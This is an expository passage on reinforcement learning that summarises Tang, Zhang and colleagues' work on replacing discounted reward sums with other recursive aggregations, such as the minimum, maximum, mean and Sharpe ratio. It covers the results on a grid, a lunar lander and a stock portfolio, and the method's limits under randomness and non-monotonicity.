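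A sequence of decisions produces a sequence of rewards, and the designer has to choose how to combine them. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the usual discounted sum with other functions, such as the minimum. This changes how rewards combine over time but not how the agent combines belief with taste. Their minimum is the lowest reward within a single run, whereas maximin uses the worst outcome across possible states of the world.

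Their method covers any summary that a program can build one reward at a time. The designer chooses a starting value, an update operation ▷ that adds a reward r to the summary τ of the rewards after it, and a final step that turns the summary into a score. The counterpart of Bellman's equation is

$$\tau(s)=r(s)\ \triangleright\ \tau(s'),$$

where s′ is the next state under the agent's policy. For the discounted sum, r ▷ τ is r + γτ. For the discounted maximum, it is the larger of r and γτ. For the mean, the summary holds the number of rewards and their sum, and the final step divides one by the other. The median doesn't fit, because no summary of fixed size is enough to compute it. If ▷ always brings two summaries closer together by at least a fixed proportion, the equation has only one solution.

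Tang and colleagues put these equations into three standard learning algorithms without changing the rewards. On a small grid, an agent that maximized its highest reward ignored penalties along the way, while one that maximized its lowest reward avoided risk. In a simulated moon landing, an agent that maximized the discounted sum of its rewards descended smoothly. One that maximized its highest reward thrust hard and crashed more often, and one that maximized its lowest reward descended cautiously. An agent that maximized the sum minus the variance stayed in the air until the run ended, because landing brings an unusually large reward and crashing an unusually large penalty, and either would increase the variance.

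They also trained an agent to divide money among 11 sectors of the American stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. The aim was a high Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Other methods replace this ratio with rewards that approximate it or add up to it.

| Method | Sharpe ratio in the test period (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Approximate ratio as reward | 0.29 ± 1.22 |
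| Rewards from successive changes in the ratio | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Tang and colleagues | 1.12 ± 0.92 |

The new method did better on average, but each average comes from only five training runs. The gap between the best two methods is little more than one standard error, so the evidence for an advantage is weak.

Random rewards complicate the choice of summary. Suppose each of two independent steps gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The expected value of the larger reward is 7.5, but the larger of the two expected rewards is 5. Sums don't have this problem, because the expected sum equals the sum of the expectations. Tang and colleagues extend their equation to probability distributions over summaries, but largely leave to future work when learning converges in such cases.

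Some of their summaries also lack monotonicity, even when nothing is random. Suppose the agent first gets a reward of 0 and then chooses between a single reward of 5 and nine rewards of 4.9. The single reward has the higher mean at that point, but once the initial 0 is counted, its mean is 2.5, against 4.41 for the longer series. Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state, and no such policy exists here. An agent that works backwards takes the single reward, which is the wrong choice for the whole run. It could avoid the mistake by including the number and sum of past rewards in the state, but they designed their method to make such additions unnecessary.
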